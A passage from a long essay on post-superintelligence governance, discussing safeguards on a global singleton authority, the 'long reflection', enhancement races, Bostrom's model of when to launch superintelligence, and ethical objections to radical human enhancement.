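The simplest limit would be to have the authority prevent wars and dangerous weapons, and leave everything else to existing governments. Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system in advance but keeping most of it switched off until an emergency. He accepts that a future government could find the system too useful to keep switched off.

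A minimal authority would also leave some problems unsolved. It could ban a virus, but to stop selection from favouring joyless minds it would have to tax and subsidise ways of living, probably forever. Its purpose could also grow, as a rule against existential threats might start with nuclear weapons and end up covering books that explain physics. An independent court could resist this, but the judges would need access to secret evidence.

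Exit rights are harder to provide in a singleton than in an ordinary country. Somebody who dislikes France can move to Spain, but nobody could leave a world authority without leaving Earth. If a singleton let colonists build an independent power within reach, it would no longer be a singleton. It could instead let people move freely between regions with very different laws. This would also restore some of the comparison and competition that a world government lacks, which is why Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

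If an emulated person moves away and her old region keeps a backup, a copy of her stays behind. A real right to leave would have to include the right to have every backup moved or deleted, and some way to check that this had happened.

A sunset clause would end the authority's powers on a fixed date, perhaps after 20 years, unless two thirds of the regions voted to renew them. Citizens could then remove a bad authority without organising a majority against it. However, as the date approached, regions that expected the authority to lapse would have good reason to start building weapons in secret. The rulers might also use their 20 years to make sure nobody could remove them. An AI system that can enforce a permanent constitution could also enforce an expiry date, but people would have to build it to do so before the rulers controlled it.

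The authority could also divide its powers so that several bodies had to approve any use of force. Suppose it has three councils, each with a 5% chance of being taken over by tyrants. If all three must approve and they fail independently, the chance that tyrants control all three is about 1 in 8,000. But if each council also has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking action in an emergency, the authority would fail to act in 14% of emergencies. If approval from any two councils were enough, both risks would be about 0.7%.

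Two out of three looks like a sensible compromise, unless one mistake is much worse than the other. If the authority faced a virus that could kill billions, a 0.7% chance of doing nothing might be too high. If it controlled armies that nobody could resist, a 0.7% chance of tyranny might be too high as well. The councils would also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if all three took advice from the same AI model.

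Of these designs, a narrow mandate and divided powers seem the most useful because they limit the authority from the start, whereas sunset clauses and exit rights depend on its willingness to give up control later. But under any of them, an authority strong enough to stop every other power might also be strong enough to ignore its own rules.

### A world after the singleton has ended

A singleton could dissolve itself once its work was done. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can disappear, for example when a cheap defence makes a weapon harmless. An authority set up to prevent engineered plagues might have no reason to exist once viruses could not survive in the air of any home. MacAskill allows that a dictator might also give up power voluntarily, though few people who had worked to rule the world would be likely to do so.

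A singleton might also fail against its will. The Palladium writer thinks a civil war between its factions would destroy any values that didn't help somebody win. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Even without rivals, a singleton might not last forever. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether a singleton could prevent every threat to its existence. Some threats, possibly including the universe running out of usable energy, might eventually destroy any agency no matter what it did, though it could delay them. This is a reasonable objection to the word "any" in Bostrom's definition, but a government that lasted until the stars burned out would be permanent for practical purposes.

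An early collapse would matter much more. The world would become multipolar again, but the inventions would remain, so the new powers might have mind copying, engineered viruses and surveillance systems from the start. The old contests would resume among people with no experience of managing them. Selection would resume too, and a region that stopped taxing its most tireless minds would start to outgrow the others.

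An orderly end would be safer, because the singleton could first destroy its worst weapons, divide the chip factories among the regions, and give each region defences that were hard to use for attack. If defence really were much easier than attack, the singleton's final division of land and star systems might last almost as long as the singleton itself would have.

Preparing for a sudden end would be more awkward, because protecting people against a singleton's collapse would also make its supremacy less certain. The regions would need trained armies, working governments and some independent control over dangerous technology, ready to take over at short notice. A region with all of those could also rebel.

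## Should the most far-reaching capabilities be held back once they are possible?

Technical difficulty probably won't delay every late capability until 2150. If people in the middle stage are to keep roughly today's bodies and minds for that long, they will have to refuse things that laboratories can already provide. A society might have good reasons to hold back some capabilities but not others, since people would lose little by refusing a new pleasure but would die for lack of a treatment for ageing.

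### Choices that nobody can take back

The case for waiting starts with how often thoughtful people have been wrong about morality. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't live well without it. People today probably hold beliefs that will look as bad to their descendants. A society can correct such mistakes, but perhaps not after it has designed its children to share its beliefs.

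MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord therefore propose a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, before doing anything large and irreversible, such as settling other star systems, it would take time to "reflect upon what we truly desire" (Ord, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). The reference entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Because humanity might last for billions of years, he compared this to spending a few minutes choosing a career.

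The long reflection would allow some enhancement. MacAskill thinks greater intelligence and empathy would be good on almost any moral view, so people might use both to reflect better. Changing what people want is riskier, because if they did so before reflecting, they would judge the future by values nobody had examined. MacAskill would also leave the judgment to humans, at least for a long time. AI systems could supply arguments, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell them to "figure out what's right and then do that".

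He now also uses a broader term, "viatopia", which he defines in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as a state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". More precisely, its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He thinks a society can improve its position without choosing a final destination, just as lost travellers can climb to higher ground before they know where to go. A viatopia would need material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also need to keep many futures possible and run its debates so that better arguments tend to win.

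The scenario's middle stage could be a viatopia, but only if people used the time to reflect on moral questions. A rich, safe society with no interest in them would gain little by waiting. MacAskill points out that this reflection might not take long, because superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking. That weakens the case for a 95-year wait, although people would still need time to understand the arguments and change their minds.

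### Pressure to follow the first users

Early users of an enhancement can also take away other people's freedom to refuse it. Suppose two candidates want a seat on a board that oversees AI, and winning it would add 20 points to either one's well-being. An implant would improve their memories but cause headaches that lower well-being by 5 points.

- If neither has the implant, each has an even chance of the seat, worth 10 points on average.
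- If only one has it, that candidate wins and ends up with 15 points, while the other gets nothing.
- If both have it, their chances are even again, but each ends up with only 5 points.

Each candidate does better with the implant whatever the other does, so both get one. Both end up worse off because they have had surgery and neither has gained an advantage over the other, just as no one sees better when everyone in Hirsch's crowd stands on tiptoe.

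The result changes if the implant also has benefits unrelated to the contest. If it gave each person an extra 8 points of enjoyment from books and conversation, both would end up with 13, and the race would do no harm. A regulator could therefore ask whether people would still want an enhancement if everyone else had it too. They would probably still want a healthier old age, but not an extra ten centimetres of height.

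A world without jobs would reduce this pressure, because most people would no longer compete for wages. Parents might still worry that their child would be the slowest in the class, and governments might worry about their rivals' armies. Keeping humans in control could add to the pressure, because if ordinary people could no longer follow what AI systems were doing, citizens might want enhanced people to supervise the systems. That would be a good reason not to wait, but relying on these supervisors would give a small group a great deal of power.

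### Who would end the wait?

People haven't agreed on how to decide when humanity has reflected enough. A majority that could end the reflection could impose its conclusion on everyone else, but if everyone had to agree, one person could prolong it forever. A reader of MacAskill's essay doubts that people who can't agree on anything important could even hold such a discussion. MacAskill has suggested a compromise in which each person gets an equal, tradable share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies. But he worries that if some moral view is correct, many people might miss it.

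A delay can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and that their successors will then have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, so the danger is greatest under a singleton, which could make waiting possible and then fail to end it.

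Waiting also affects the values people are supposed to be examining. Someone who grew up under a century-long ban might find enhanced people disgusting only because she had never met one. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, which favours reflection, says there may be only a short time to lock in good conditions for it. In that case, somebody would have to choose the rules of the debate before it began, and those rules could favour some conclusions over others.

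Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. One reader in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* attributes this to a difference in values, because Hanson has little interest in making the distant future match what people value today. Someone who shares his attitude has much less to gain from a long reflection.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that keeping options open helps most if wise and compassionate people eventually choose among them, but if such people are in control, they have probably already avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. These objections seem stronger against one long reflection that ends in a final verdict than against separate delays for particular technologies, which people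 could review every few years.

### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a new technology could cure ageing, delaying it by a year would deny many of the people who died that year the chance of a much longer life.

A simple model compares this cost with the benefit of extra safety. Let r be the share of people now alive who die in a year, and p the chance that launching the technology today would kill everybody. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p. If the launch happens a year later and its risk has fallen by d, that person has to survive both the year and the launch, with probability (1 − r)(1 − p + d). The two are equal when

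d = r(1 − p)/(1 − r),

which is very close to r(1 − p) when r is small. If r is 0.75% and p is 10%, d is about 0.7 percentage points. A one-year delay is therefore good for people now alive, on average, if it lowers the risk from 10% to less than 9.3%.

The model assumes that a successful launch gives every survivor an equally long and good life, that a failure kills everyone, and that the delay creates no other dangers. It gives no value to the extra year itself or to anyone not yet born. It also leaves out a conflict of interest between old and young. At the death rates in the earlier ageing-drug trial example, an 82-year-old has a 6.4% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile for her only if it lowered the risk of a failed launch by about 6.2 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07% chance of dying, so a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough.

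Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the same trade-off in much more detail for superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

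That comparison is very stark because it leaves out the option of waiting. When Bostrom adds it, the best time to launch is

t = (1/s) × ln(p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)),

where p₀ is the risk today, s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If t is negative, people should launch at once. The table applies this formula.

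| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | no wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These rates are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. People gain little by waiting when safety improves slowly, and they don't need to wait long when it improves very quickly. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the next year but accounts for the aging of today's population. At that rate, a one-year delay when the risk is 10% would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, so waiting is harder to justify in his model than in the simpler one.

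Bostrom then allows for people's caution about risk, which lengthens the wait, because few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens the wait. Researchers could also make much faster progress on safety once they had the actual system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and pausing just before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause at that point is often months or a few years. From the standpoint of people now alive, this is a strong argument against a 95-year middle stage, unless they have another way to avoid dying of old age.

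In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. His point about consent is good, because an average gain in life expectancy doesn't give anybody the right to risk other people's lives. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

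### If future generations count

Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, who were central to his earlier work. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Still, a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that calculation, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only people now alive are counted, it would have to lower the risk by 0.7 points.

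However, this favours waiting only if waiting is safe. If a society in the middle stage had a 1% chance each year of destroying itself or permanently losing control, r in the simple model would be 1%, even for someone who cared only about future generations. At p = 10%, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The long reflection therefore begins only after humanity has made itself secure. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which balances the same two kinds of risk, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and warns that selfish decision-makers would accept even more.

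Some people reject the appeal to the far future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to treating AI as a unique case where the possibility of extinction outweighs everything else. Bostrom also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but he says in the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never do it. Most people probably care about future generations but don't think those generations outweigh everyone alive today, so they would accept a longer delay than the 2026 model suggests and a much shorter one than *Astronomical Waste* would allow.

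### If doctors can treat ageing first

Far fewer people would die during a wait if medicine could treat ageing without the dangerous technology. If only 1 in 1,400 people died each year, the break-even reduction at p = 10% would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.06. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that will soon slow age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. His numerical results change less than this example implies, partly because he assumes that people care 3% less about each later year. If he assumes 1.5% instead, the best waits are longer.

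In the scenario, far-superhuman AI exists by 2055, yet people born in 2060 still grow old and die. If ten billion people lived to 90 on average, about 110 million would die each year, and more than ten billion over the 95 years. If biology is the obstacle, nobody is to blame for those deaths. But if a safe treatment for aging existed and governments withheld it, the dangers of copying minds or settling space would not justify their decision, because they could allow the treatment without allowing either.

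The scenario is therefore easier to defend if people in the middle stage get treatments for ageing as soon as these are safe, but postpone uploading, copying and deep changes to the mind. They would live much longer than people do today but otherwise remain recognisably human. They could also finish a reflection they had started, even if it took 10,000 years, which is more than a hundred ordinary lifetimes. Longer lives would make it harder to replace bad rulers, but term limits are a much less drastic remedy than letting everyone die.

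### Between a ban and free use

A ban on enhancement could backfire in many of the ways Bostrom thinks an AI pause could. Clinics could move to the least careful countries, police could need intrusive powers to find users, and a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Allowing free use avoids these problems but leaves nobody responsible for harm to third parties. The best rule probably depends on whether users can reverse an enhancement and on who else it might harm.

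| Capability | Can the user go back? | Who else might it harm? | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for ageing | Usually, by stopping | Few people, if leaders have term limits | Open to everyone after safety trials |
| Drugs for mood and attention | Usually | Few people, unless somebody imposes them | Adults decide, and no employer may require them |
| Brain implants | Partly | Rivals who feel they must follow | Small groups first |
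| Genetic enhancement | No | The child, who had no say | Disease prevention first |
| Uploading that destroys the brain | No | Few people, until copying begins | Dying volunteers first |
| Copying minds | Only by deleting a mind | Everyone, through votes and incomes | Strict limits everywhere |

Staged access means letting a small group use a technology and watching what happens before letting more people use it. This limits the damage from unexpected side effects, but a small trial can miss rare ones. If 1,000 volunteers used an implant for ten years without serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million people harmed among a billion users. If a trial with 100,000 volunteers also found no serious harm, that upper limit would fall to about 30,000 people. Even a perfect trial wouldn't reveal harms that arise only at large numbers, such as problems that a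 trillion uploads would cause but a thousand wouldn't.

Governments would also have to decide who goes first. Selling early access would give the rich a head start that might be hard to reverse. Dying people have the least to lose by going first, but they may feel unable to refuse. A lottery among informed volunteers seems fairest for enhancements that give an advantage, while medical need is a better rule for treatments that save lives.

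Starting with reversible steps seems sensible, but people may not want to go back once they have changed. A drug could make someone so content that she sees no reason to stop taking it, even though she had wanted to try it for only a year. One safeguard would be to require a planned break, so that she decides whether to continue while off the drug. That wouldn't work for uploading or anything that changes the mind permanently.

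Separate communities could instead follow different rules. Forethought cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which people pursue different ideals, are free to leave and can't impose their ideal on others. MacAskill's version relies on free choice to let the best societies win over time, but a less attractive society could win by growing faster. The Amish refuse many technologies while living among people who use them, but they depend on the surrounding state for protection. An unenhanced community would similarly need neighbours who respected its land and laws, or an authority that made them do so.

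Some transhumanists would start from "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body and mind or to leave them alone. This strongly supports letting an adult take a risky drug that affects only her. It gives much less support to designing a child or making a million copies of oneself that can vote, because other people bear the consequences. The right to refuse enhancement also needs protection. A law could forbid employers, schools and insurers from demanding it, but couldn't stop people from preferring enhanced rivals.

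### Objections to radical enhancement altogether

Some people would refuse radical enhancement even if it were safe and available to everybody. One objection, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that a normal lifespan is enough. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. He thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Many old people therefore want to keep living even in poor health, but nobody yet knows how they would feel after 500 years of life.

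The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. If your character stayed the same, you would run out of things that mattered to you, and if it changed enough to avoid boredom, you might have little reason to care about the person you became. Transhumanists can reply that someone who was bored after 300 years could stop the treatment, and that the possibility of boredom then is a poor reason to die at 80.

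Michael Sandel, another philosopher, objects to the wish to master everything about human life. He thinks parents should accept children as gifts and stay open to traits they didn't choose. He separates healing from enhancement, so he can accept that medicine already corrects much of what nature gives, such as a child's leukaemia. His worry about parents remains even if that line is blurred, because a child whose parents paid for musical talent may find it harder to give up the piano.

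Bostrom and Ord have a general reply, the "reversal test". If someone thinks it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence or lifespan, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. If lowering it would be bad too, the critic should explain why the present level happens to be best. A critic might answer that families, schools and laws have adapted to the present level, so large changes in either direction would do harm. That is a reason to change slowly, and perhaps not very far, but it doesn't show that the present level is ideal.

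Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, fears that human enhancement could undermine equal rights, because he thinks those rights depend on a shared human nature. Transhumanists reply that people already have equal rights despite very different abilities. But enhancement could create a gap in intelligence far larger than any between adults today, perhaps as large as the gap between adults and toddlers, who aren't allowed to vote. A constitution could guarantee unenhanced people an equal vote, but enhanced people would have to keep respecting it after they no longer needed anyone else's help.
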